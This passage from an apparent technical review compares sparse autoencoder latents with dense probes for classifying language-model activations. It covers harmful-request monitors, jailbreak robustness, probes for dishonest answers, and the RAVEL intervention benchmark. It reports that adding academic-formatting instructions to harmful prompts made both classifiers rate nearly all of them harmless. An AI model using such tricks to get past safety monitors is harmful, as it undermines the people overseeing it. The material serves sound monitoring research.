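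SAE probes might do worse on altered texts because they rely on latents that only happened to match the labels in training, or because their relevant latents themselves fail on the new texts. To test the first explanation, the researchers took the top eight latents for three tasks, used a language model to rank them by the relevance of their descriptions, and removed the least relevant ones. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUC on altered texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for the inference task, but did not help with recognising politicians, the third task. These gains were small compared with the drop caused by the altered texts, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

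The "living room" task supports the second explanation. Its best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", was therefore too broad, and testing on English texts alone could not have revealed the error.

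If the latent had been inactive on all the French texts, they would all have tied and the AUC would have been 0.5, so the AUC of 0.64 suggests that something else in those texts activated it. The latent described as responding to laboratory equipment scored slightly higher (0.65), and Kantamneni and colleagues suspect either a poor description or a flaw in the French test set. Gemma may still have a representation of living rooms that works across languages but is missing from this dictionary.

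### Using latents to check the data

The researchers also looked for the best single latent for each dataset and had a language model describe it. Some descriptions fitted the task, but others didn't, for various reasons.

| Task | AUC of the latent | Description of the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the athlete a basketball player? | 0.943 | Basketball teams, players and terms |
| Is the place in Italy? | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
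| Is the headline from the Obama years? | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |
| Is the article in a given news category? (three tasks) | 0.988 to 0.991 | Mathematical or programming notation |

In the Italian case, Kantamneni and colleagues think the description is wrong and the latent does respond to Italian concepts. In the news tasks, the same latent separated three different categories almost perfectly, which they attribute to text length. A latent with an AUC of 0.99 may therefore not represent the attribute on the label.

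Finding such shortcuts is itself useful. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. To look for the same flaw without an SAE, the researchers ran the logistic regression probe on more than 2.5 million tokens of ordinary text, and it too was most active on punctuation. They concede that the SAE was more convenient because public descriptions of its latents already exist. A dense probe also combines everything it uses into one score, so the examples that activate it most might not reveal a second or third shortcut.

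The most favourable result for latents came from CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent in the largest dictionary responded to ungrammatical text and had an AUC of 0.76. Many of its apparent errors were mislabelled sentences, such as "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical. Logistic regression also exposed labelling mistakes like these. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority judgement disagreed with CoLA's label for 25% of them.

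They then trained three detectors on the original labels: logistic regression, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and a classifier that used only the ungrammaticality latent. All three were about equally accurate when scored against the language models' verdicts. But on the sentences where those verdicts contradicted the CoLA labels, the single-latent classifier did better than the SAE probe, which did considerably better than logistic regression.

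The choice of sentences explains this result, because it favours detectors that follow their training labels loosely. A probe that had learned CoLA's labels perfectly would be wrong on every one of these sentences, whereas a classifier with one latent cannot memorise individual mistakes. But since that classifier's overall accuracy was about the same as logistic regression's, it must have been somewhat less accurate on the other sentences. The verdicts may also contain errors, since human judges in an earlier check had disagreed with only 13% of the labels. The case shows that a latent can help to find mislabelled examples, but it is weak evidence that latents work better with wrong labels in general, especially since they had no such advantage in the experiment with flipped labels.

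### Studies with more positive results

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that latents could match raw activations and sometimes beat them, though they called their results preliminary. They trained logistic regressions on machine-written examples to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, then tested them on several more machine-written sets and one set labelled "human". The activations came from the middle layer of a small 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the SAEs' training data included extra biology text.

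When the researchers took each latent's highest value over the whole prompt, the latents did about as well as or slightly better than raw activations on the machine-written sets. On the "human" set, raw activations did slightly better with Claude 3 Sonnet. Latents had their clearest advantage on a set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). There, the AUC was 0.96 for latents and 0.90 for raw activations.

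This result seems to conflict with the "living room" latent's failure in French, but harmful intent is a more abstract attribute than a particular phrase, and the Anthropic classifier could use many latents from an SAE trained on extra text about the subject. Each result also comes from a single task.

The latents also helped to expose a flaw in both classifiers. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headings. The researchers added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers, including the ordinary probe that used no latents, rated almost all of the 900 results as harmless. An attack based on the most heavily weighted raw dimensions was much less effective. It used phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!" The latents were therefore useful for auditing the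 ordinary probe, whether or not they made a better classifier.

Bricken and colleagues also found that the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, classified the prompts about as well as the latents did. They suggest that the L1 penalty had shrunk the latents' values and left traces of every attribute in the error. If so, good classification by latents doesn't show that the SAE has separated the relevant information from the rest of the activation.

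Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a more consistent advantage. They used three Gemma 2 models and tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and toxic text in five languages. They summed each latent's values over all the tokens, then set totals above 1 to 1 and all others to 0. They trained a logistic regression on the results for every latent in the dictionary and compared it with a probe on the last token's raw activation and a classifier based on word frequencies.

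The measure was macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores. On the toxicity task, classifiers using one-or-zero latents scored between 0.85 and 0.90 across training set sizes. The probe on raw activations scored between 0.80 and 0.85, and probes restricted to a few latents chosen by mean difference scored between 0.75 and 0.80. Classifiers trained on English and tested on other languages scored 15% to 20% lower than those trained on the test language.

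The latents' advantage was less consistent when classifiers were trained on one language and tested on another. The full set of latents scored highest with the best settings, but averaged over all settings it scored below the few latents chosen by mean difference, and its results varied more. Comparing methods by their best results favours the one that varies most, so the average is a better guide when the settings must be chosen in advance.

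Gallifant and colleagues also used latents to predict whether a 9-billion-parameter model would answer a question correctly. Latents from the 2-billion-parameter model predicted this nearly as well as the larger model's own latents, and sometimes better. Probes on raw activations generally did worse than latents, but as in the other tasks, those probes used only the last token, while the latents came from the whole text.

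### The dispute over pooling

Bricken and colleagues took the maximum of each sparse autoencoder latent over the prompt, and did the same for each dimension of the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues object that this makes probes on raw activations a weak baseline, because a single raw dimension usually has no meaning of its own.

In the three-dimensional model from the worked example, Rome has the activation (3, −3, −3), Naples has (−3, 3, −3) and Innsbruck has (−3, −3, 3). If a text mentions all three, taking the highest value in each dimension gives (3, 3, 3), which is the activation of Lyon, so a probe for "in France" would give a false positive. Pooling the latents avoids this error because the French latent is zero for all three cities, so its maximum is also zero.

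A fairer baseline lets the probe learn which tokens matter. Kantamneni and colleagues trained an attention-pooled probe with two vectors, q and v:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation of token t. The vector v scores each token for the attribute, and q determines the token's weight aₜ in the average. If only two words of a long text are relevant, the probe can give them nearly all the weight.

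They compared the methods on 60 randomly chosen datasets, using 128 latents for the SAE probes.

| SAE probes read | Baselines read | SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| The last token | The last token | 2.2% |
| Each latent's maximum over the text | The last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention pooling, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

Pooling the latents raised the SAE probes' win rate about ninefold, to 19.6%, and pooling the raw activations as well cut it to 8.7%. On the task of recognising places in Manhattan, logistic regression on the last token had an AUC of 0.78, no SAE probe exceeded 0.81, and the attention-pooled probe reached 0.87. None of the win rates corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 60 datasets, but they match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Whatever the exact count, the drop to 8.7% comes from only a handful of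 datasets.

Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention pooling might improve both methods. They also warned that taking the maximum over a prompt gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents, which might make it overfit to machine-written text. That could explain why reading only the last token worked better on their "human" set.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 138 studies, argues that the evidence does not show that the positive results came only from weak baselines. Both Kantamneni and colleagues and Gallifant and colleagues tested pooled latents, so pooling alone cannot explain why they disagree. Their studies differ in several other ways.

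| | Bricken and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Prompts about biological weapons | Mostly safety-related tasks, one of them in five languages | 113 varied yes-or-no tasks |
| Latents | All, with an L1 penalty | All, reduced to one or zero | 16 or 128 |
| Pooling of latents | Maximum or last token | Sum | Last token, or maximum in one experiment |
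| Pooling of raw activations | Maximum or last token | Last token | Last token, or attention in one experiment |

According to the survey, the pooling experiment shows that the choice of baseline affects the results in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, but it cannot show why results differ between studies. Finding the cause would take an experiment that kept the model, layer, data, labels and tuning effort the same and changed only one factor at a time, such as the pooling or the selection of latents.

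Kantamneni and colleagues tried to reconcile the studies by replacing their pooled latents with ones and zeros, using the same threshold as Gallifant and colleagues, and the results got worse. But this only partly matched the other study's method, because they had taken the maximum instead of the sum and had kept only 128 latents. Many weak activations can add up to more than the threshold of 1, but the maximum exceeds 1 only if a single activation does. Gallifant and colleagues say that their results may be specific to the task and that the disagreement needs further work.

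None of the three studies compared the full set of binary latents with an attention-pooled probe on the same safety-related tasks. The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned probe when the attribute is known and labelled examples are available. The results from the 113 datasets support this advice, because attention pooling improved the baselines and did not require training an SAE.

### Laughter, emotion and accent in a speech model

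SAE latents have performed almost as well as raw activations in at least one case outside text. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech system that uses a small language model. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the 896-dimensional activations of several of the language model's layers. They also trained logistic regressions to detect laughter, four emotions and eleven accents from the final token of a speech recording, with 500 neutral recordings as negative examples.

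| AUC at layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter, raw activation | 0.885 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Laughter, all latents | 0.866 | 0.948 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Laughter, one latent | 0.508 | 0.805 | 0.909 | 0.924 | 0.929 | 0.695 | 0.831 |
| Emotions on average, one latent | 0.507 | 0.886 | 0.763 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.887 | 0.856 |
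| Accents on average, one latent | 0.510 | 0.762 | 0.925 | 0.923 | 0.835 | 0.789 | 0.836 |

From layer 8 onwards, the full set of latents detected laughter almost as well as the raw activation did, so the SAE had kept the information about laughter. Koriagin and colleagues do not report how well the full set of latents detected emotion and accent, although raw activations also detected both with an AUC of at least 0.998 from layer 8.

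Single latents did clearly worse, with a best AUC of about 0.93. That latent ranks a random neutral recording above a random recording of laughter about 7% of the time, while the probe on raw activations almost never does. A better single latent may exist, because the researchers picked the one with the largest weight in the full probe, which is not necessarily the one that works best alone. However, they computed those weights from all five parts of the data, including the parts they later used for testing, which may have raised the scores slightly.

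A larger problem, which affects all the rows, is that the recordings of laughter, emotional speech and accents each came from a different collection, and the neutral recordings came from another. A probe could have separated the classes by microphone or background noise, in which case an AUC of 1.000 would be weak evidence that it had detected laughter. The Welsh and New Zealand accents each came from one speaker, so those probes may have recognised the speaker's voice rather than the accent.

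Koriagin and colleagues also changed latents while the system was speaking, which avoids this confusion between collections. Increasing a laughter latent at layer 20 raised the probability of laughter, measured by a separate classifier, from 0.015 to 0.791. Yet the single latent chosen for classification at that layer had an AUC of only 0.695. A layer's classification scores can therefore be a poor guide to how much its latents influence the output.

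### Limits of the 113-dataset study

Kantamneni and colleagues describe classification as a proxy for the usefulness of SAEs, though a better one than reconstruction error, and do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. One such task is discovering attributes that nobody thought to label, which the 113 datasets cannot test. Unlike AxBench, which starts from concepts described in words, the study starts from labelled datasets. A later benchmark uses the same 113 datasets to rank SAEs.

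The researchers also note that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give probes only a small advantage. Many of the attributes, such as whether a headline made the front page, probably depend on a large number of features. Even if a perfect SAE represented each feature with its own latent, a probe restricted to 16 latents could still do worse than a dense probe. The researchers therefore suggest repeating the comparison on small models whose true features are known. They add that more work might improve the SAE probes, but that the baselines should receive the same effort.

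The main experiments used only layer 20, where the baselines did best, which may have further disadvantaged the SAE probes. A model might represent an attribute with a few clear features at one layer and only indirectly at another. A dense probe can still detect an indirectly represented attribute by combining many weak signals, but a probe with 16 latents has far fewer signals to combine.

The speech model shows that the choice of layer can matter much more for latents than for dense probes. Between layers 16 and 20, the AUC of the single laughter latent fell from 0.929 to 0.695, while the AUC of the probe on raw activations stayed at 1.000. The probe with all 16,384 latents also lost nothing. Probes with 16 or 128 latents fall between these two cases, so the effect of layer choice on the 113 datasets could be large or negligible. The quiver test could settle the question if it included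 every method at several layers and used the validation data to choose among them.

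## Detecting concepts named in words, and harmful requests

Someone who wants to detect an attribute may have no labelled dataset for it, only a phrase such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". If an SAE's latents have written descriptions, the person can search them and use the matching latent at once. A probe needs examples first, but a language model can write enough of them for less than a cent. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested which method gives the better detector.

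### How AxBench builds its tests

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists descriptions of the latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini wrote most of these descriptions. Wu and colleagues drew 500 for each of four sites in the instruction-tuned versions of two models: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. This choice of concepts should favour the SAEs, since each concept already has a latent that supposedly represents it.

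The researchers then produced texts for each concept in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini decides whether the concept belongs to ordinary text, code or mathematics, and the researchers draw instructions of that kind from existing datasets.
2. For the positive examples, GPT-4o-mini answers an instruction and works the concept into the answer, if possible without repeating the words of the description.
3. For the negative examples, Gemma answers instructions of all three kinds with no concept in the prompt. All the concepts share these negatives.
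4. For the hard negatives, GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, looks for an unrelated meaning of one of them, and writes an answer that uses the word in that other sense.

One concept in the benchmark is "terms related to root in mathematical contexts". A hard negative for it could be a text about the roots of a tree, which a detector that responds to the word alone would wrongly flag. The hard negatives appear only in the test data, so no method can train on them.

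Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. Every method scores each token, and the researchers pool these scores into one per text and compute the AUC. They define the measure using the highest token score but mention the mean when they discuss the results, so it is unclear which rule produced the published numbers.

### Probes against latents

Three of the methods learn a direction from the training examples: the difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning). The probe is trained here on single tokens, each given the label of its text. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction w for both detecting a concept and steering the model towards it. Its detection score for an activation x is ReLU(w·x). During training, the method averages the k highest scores in a text and adds w, multiplied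 by that average, to every activation. It then adjusts w to make the positive texts more probable under the altered model, while an L1 penalty pushes the remaining scores towards zero.

The researchers tried two ways of choosing an SAE latent. The first was to take the latent whose description supplied the concept. The second was to take the latent with the highest AUC on the 144 training examples, regardless of its description.

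| AUC | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| GPT-4o-mini rating the text | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| SAE latent chosen by labels | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
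| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |

The top three averages do not differ significantly. The latent chosen by its description scores 0.247 below the difference in means. Choosing the latent by labels closes 0.222 of this gap, or 90%, with a range of 82% to 95% across individual sites. Most of the SAEs' poor result therefore comes from using the wrong latent for the concept, and the best latent found scores only about 0.025 below a supervised direction.

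Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions for the gap, because Neuronpedia's labelling favours concepts tied to particular tokens and misses more abstract ones. But their instructions to GPT-4o-mini also discourage using the words of the description, so a latent that responds to exactly those words will miss many positives, even if its description is only slightly too broad. For this reason, 90% of the gap should not be attributed to wrong descriptions alone.

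Choosing by labels can also select a latent that detects writing style instead of the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a latent that responds to GPT-4o-mini's style could score well on any concept. The classifier on word counts, which doesn't use the network's activations, did almost as well as the latent chosen by labels. Wu and colleagues included it because texts written by language models have statistical biases that such a classifier can use. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, which makes style less useful for telling them from the positives, but they make up only part of the test data. The probes could use style too, so this problem casts more doubt on the high scores than on the ranking.

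The SAEs had no advantage on rare concepts either. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives, reducing positives to about 1% of the texts, and compared the methods by F1 at each one's best threshold. The ranking hardly changed, although a latent that is zero on most texts might be expected to produce fewer false positives.

Wu and colleagues also found a way to detect a concept from only a phrase, without using an SAE. The methods in the table that beat the SAE all use examples of the concept, except GPT-4o-mini's rating. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 directions for about 16,000 concepts, then finetuned Gemma-2-2B to predict a concept's direction from its description. For concepts held out from this training, the predicted directions reached an AUC of 0.945 at layer 20 of the 2B model and 0.965 at layer 20 of the 9B model, compared with 0.755 and 0.631 for the described SAE latents. However,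 the held-out descriptions came from the same lists as the training ones, so phrases that people write themselves might give worse results.

### Steering with the same directions

AxBench also measures steering, in which researchers change a model's activations to bring a concept into its answers. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on average. ReFT-r1 scored 0.543, the difference in means 0.239, the described latent 0.165 and the linear probe 0.098. Although the probe was among the best detectors, it was one of the worst methods for steering. Choosing latents by labels, which had greatly improved detection, lowered their steering score slightly, to 0.157.

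In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They discarded Neuronpedia's descriptions and named latents after the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a latent received the tag "baseball" if the share of tokens on which it was active predicted that tag well. They kept the 50 best matches and steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, using much sparser SAEs (L0 of about 10). On several forums, the latents scored about as well as AxBench's reference score for this model, about 0.6, for LoRA, a finetuning method that trains small additional matrices. They still scored below prompting.

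The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, where it applied to different concepts. When they reran prompting on the new tags, its score improved too, so the tags are probably easier than Neuronpedia's descriptions. They also describe choosing a separate steering strength for each latent as a change from AxBench, although Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept. Their better evidence is the rating for the concept alone, on which latents and prompting scored nearly the same. A well-named latent does tend to bring its concept into the text. But the 50 best matches are concepts that the dictionary represents well, whereas a user with a particular concept in mind has to use whatever latent the dictionary has. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

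### Detecting harmful intent

A company that monitors a chatbot for harmful requests needs a detector that works on tricks nobody has tried before. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE latents would be better at this than a dense probe. They expected the latents to do better because a dense probe can pick up any pattern that fits its training data, while a probe limited to a few latents should rely on the most important concepts and so work on new data too.

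They labelled requests by the user's intent, so a harmful request stays positive even if a jailbreak (text meant to get around the model's safety training) gets the model to answer. They also wrapped requests in instructions that make them harmless, such as counting the words in the request. A detector that only recognises dangerous words would wrongly flag these wrapped requests.

| | Training and validation | Test on new distribution |
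|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), prompts that merely sound toxic, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role play and a string of characters found by optimisation | Two others |
| Harmless wrappers | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

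The researchers used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B and usually took each feature's highest value over the prompt. Using only the value at the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well. They suspect that the model concentrates information about harm at that marker, which would explain why pooling values across the prompt helped less here than in the biological-weapons study by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues.

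The dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 in training, 1.0 in validation and 0.999 on the new distribution. Single latents did clearly worse and could not fit even the training data, although the best one came close to the dense probe in some cases. Probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap, and with about 20 they fitted the training data. These probes were nearly perfect on held-out examples from the training distribution, but their performance dropped more than the dense probe's on the new jailbreaks, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

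Smith and colleagues tested whether the SAEs' training data caused the gap. The public SAEs had not been trained on conversations with the model, so the researchers trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data did not clearly improve the results further, and neither did adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data.

They also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. This probe can use every latent at once, so any loss must come from the SAE and not from the limit on the number of latents. Compared with a probe on the original activation, it lost only 0.0018 on ordinary test data but 0.048 on the new distribution. With the SAE trained further on chats, the losses were 0.0024 and 0.039. Testing only on ordinary data would therefore have missed nearly all of the loss. If these figures are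 differences in AUC, the probe on reconstructions ranks roughly one pair in 20 or 25 wrongly under the new jailbreaks, against about one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activation.

The dense probe succeeded, but its threshold might fail on new data, as the thresholds of the harmful-request probes did in the study of distilled models. The latents also helped the researchers prepare the data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the original sources, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison, and they acknowledge that the dense probe might otherwise have learned them. They think simpler methods could have found the same flaws, as they did in the study of 113 datasets.

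### Would a perfect dictionary generalise better?

Smith and colleagues took their result, together with similar failures elsewhere, as a reason to give SAE research lower priority. Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, disagreed with part of that inference. He argued that even if an SAE split activations completely into understandable latents, a sparse probe on those latents might not generalise substantially better than a dense one. He read the experiment as a test of whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. If it does not, the failure shows a limit of interpretability in general and is weak evidence about the quality of SAEs.

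The question-mark latent illustrates his point. A perfect dictionary would contain such a latent, because question marks are a real attribute of text. On the uncleaned data, a probe with one latent could well have selected it, and would have labeled any harmful request phrased as a question harmless. Sparsity limits how many concepts a probe uses but doesn't help it choose the right ones.

Smith and colleagues had raised much the same doubt. They list four possible reasons for the failure, two of which would apply even to a perfect SAE. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and misleading patterns may have latents just as good as those of the real signal. The other two are faults of existing SAEs, which may represent the relevant concepts badly or lack some of them. They guess that several of these reasons apply together.

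In the exchange with Marks, they defended their conclusion on practical grounds. They had changed their minds because of several failed applications and known defects such as feature absorption, and this experiment was only part of the evidence. They also argued that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if a linear probe can do this and SAEs cannot. They would have accepted a slightly lower score, but thought a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concept, either because the SAE was poor or because the model had no such concept. They added that their own team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

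The two sides are partly answering different questions. The practical argument is enough for someone choosing a detector, because the reason for the SAE's failure hardly matters to them. If the question is whether SAEs decompose activations correctly, Marks's objection holds against the results with a few latents but not against the test on reconstructions. A perfect decomposition would rebuild the activation exactly and the probe would lose nothing, so the losses of 0.039 and 0.048 are evidence of a defect in these particular SAEs.

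Marks thinks a fairer experiment would have a person read what the latents represent and exclude the irrelevant ones. He and his colleagues had used this approach to stop an occupation classifier from relying on gender, without any gender labels. He concedes that this result became less impressive when it later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well on the same task. A similar approach in the 113-dataset study, dropping latents with irrelevant descriptions, brought only small gains.

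Another reader in the discussion with Marks questioned the labels. The model may have its own concept that overlaps with harmful intent but doesn't match the benchmark's definition, and an SAE latent for that concept would score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request, which would be a fairer test of such a latent.

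### Training on a handful of positive examples

Smith and colleagues had thousands of training examples, but for the most serious kinds of misbehaviour there may be only two or three confirmed cases and a huge number of harmless ones. Earlier tests with scarce labels had either reduced positive and negative examples together or kept at least 5% of the examples positive. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied probes trained on as few as one positive example and hundreds or thousands of negatives.

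One task was to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and the other was to recognise dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B. The second task used a benchmark in which the model first answers a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and is then pressured to give a false answer. It included only questions that the model had answered correctly at first, so that a probe had to detect dishonesty rather than ignorance.

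The study compared 13 probes. Twelve of them paired one of three types (linear probes, SAE probes and probes based on similarity to the average of each class) with one of four ways of pooling tokens, and the other was an attention-pooled probe. The SAE probes used the 1,024 latents with the largest mean differences. Training sets contained either equal numbers of positives and negatives or all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

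| Average change from using all the negatives (five best probes) | 1 to 10 positives | 50 to 150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, AUC | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Spam, recall at 1% false alarms | +0.093 | +0.015 |
| Dishonesty, AUC | +0.055 | +0.007 |
| Dishonesty, recall at 1% false alarms | +0.034 | +0.041 |
| Spam probes tested on text messages, AUC | +0.012 | −0.011 |
| Spam probes tested on text messages, recall at 1% false alarms | −0.031 | −0.059 |

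Extra negative examples helped most when there were fewest positive ones, probably because they show how ordinary emails vary and so which differences a probe should ignore. They did not clearly help on text messages, where recall fell. A monitor for new kinds of misbehaviour would also face data unlike its training examples, so extra negatives may help it less than they helped on emails.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam emails based on the few real examples. Doubling the positives with these emails raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real examples did. With 10 or 20 times as many, performance fell, apparently because the probes learned the style of the synthetic emails. SAE probes, however, kept improving at these ratios.

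This exception is the study's most favourable result for SAEs, but it measures how much the SAE probes gained from synthetic data. Tyagi and Heimersheim do not claim that SAE probes were better than linear probes with few positive examples. Their SAE probes also only loosely test the idea that a few meaningful latents need fewer labels, because 1,024 latents out of 16,384 is more than a few.

The choice of latents also becomes unreliable with so little data. If the only positive example is a spam email about cheap watches, the mean-difference rule cannot distinguish a latent for spam from a latent for watches. Adding negatives will not separate the two unless some of them mention watches. A linear probe has the same problem, so both methods need varied positives.

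This result and the lack of an average gain on the 113 datasets leave little support for the claim that SAEs help when labels are scarce. Extra negatives and a modest number of synthetic positives are easy to obtain, and linear probes can use both without an SAE. The evidence is still limited for the cases that matter most, because spam is an easy concept for a modern language model and each model was probed at a single layer. Synthetic positives may also be hard to obtain for misbehaviour that no trusted model can imitate.

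## Changing one attribute and not the others: the RAVEL benchmark

Detection scores don't measure whether the model uses an attribute, so testing this requires an intervention. If the model represents the attribute separately, an intervention should be able to change that attribute and nothing else. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the RAVEL benchmark on this idea and used it to compare SAE latents, probes and several methods that learn directly from interventions.

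### Swapping part of an activation

A model completes the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". Suppose a method identifies part of the activation as encoding the continent. To test this, a researcher runs the model on a second prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", and copies the value of that part from Tokyo's activation into Paris's. If the model now answers "Asia", that part influences which continent the model gives. The researcher then makes the same swap while the model processes "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it changes to "Japanese", the part also encodes the language.

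This is an interchange intervention. Paris is the base, whose activation the researcher changes, and Tokyo is the source, which supplies the copied value. The model computes that value for a real input, whereas a value chosen by hand could put the model in a state that no text produces.

When the part is a linear subspace, the swap is

x_new = x_base + RᵀR(x_source − x_base)

where the rows of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. In the three-dimensional model from the worked example, Paris has the activation (6, 0, 0), Naples has (−3, 3, −3), and "in France" lies along (1, 1, 1). The component of Paris in that direction is (2, 2, 2), and the component of Naples is (−1, −1, −1). The swap therefore gives

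(6, 0, 0) − (2, 2, 2) + (−1, −1, −1) = (3, −3, −3)

This is the activation of Rome, a capital outside France. The edit removed "in France" from the activation of Paris, kept "national capital", and did not add "seaport". Copying the whole activation would have produced the activation of Naples.

With an SAE, the researcher encodes both activations, copies the chosen latents and decodes the result. The latents of Paris are 2, 2, 0, 0, and copying the first one from Naples gives 0, 2, 0, 0, which decodes to (2, −2, −2). Paris is again a capital outside France, but the strength of "national capital" is 2 instead of 3. The researcher didn't change that latent, so the loss comes from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of Paris.

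### Entities, attributes and splits

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) covers five types of entity. Huang and colleagues tested Meta's Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, and kept only the entities and prompt templates on which it was most accurate. Otherwise, a wrong answer after a swap might only mean that the model would have been wrong without the swap too.

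| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Kept for Llama2-7B | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 800 | 97.1% |
| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 600 | 94.3% |
| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 600 | 95.1% |
| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 400 | 94.3% |
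| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 400 | 96.4% |

Some prompts are plain sentences, and others are formatted like data files, with a field for the city and an empty field for the continent. The source can also be a Wikipedia sentence that mentions an entity without prompting for any attribute.

The benchmark divides its data in two ways. The Entity split uses half of the entities for training and a quarter each for validation and testing, with the same templates throughout. The Context split divides the templates in these proportions and keeps the entities the same, so a method can do well on it by memorising facts about particular entities. Linear probes that Huang and colleagues trained at layer 7 predicted nearly every attribute with an accuracy of 1.00 on new templates. But on new entities, their accuracy was 0.96 for a city's continent, 0.78 for its country,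 0.18 for its latitude and 0.00 for the past tense of a verb. The past tense score was bound to be zero because each verb has its own past tense, and a classifier cannot predict a class it has never seen.

### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Three scores summarise the swaps for an attribute A:

Cause(A) = share of swaps after which a prompt about A gets the source's value

Iso(A) = share of swaps after which a prompt about another attribute still gets the base's value, averaged over the other attributes

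Disentangle(A) = ½ × (Cause(A) + Iso(A))

If swapping the continent changes the answer from "Europe" to "Asia" in 70 of 100 cases, Cause is 70%. If the answers to prompts about the other attributes stay the same in 90% of cases, Iso is 90% and Disentangle, the average of the two, is 80%. The benchmark averages Disentangle over the attributes of each entity type and then over the five types.

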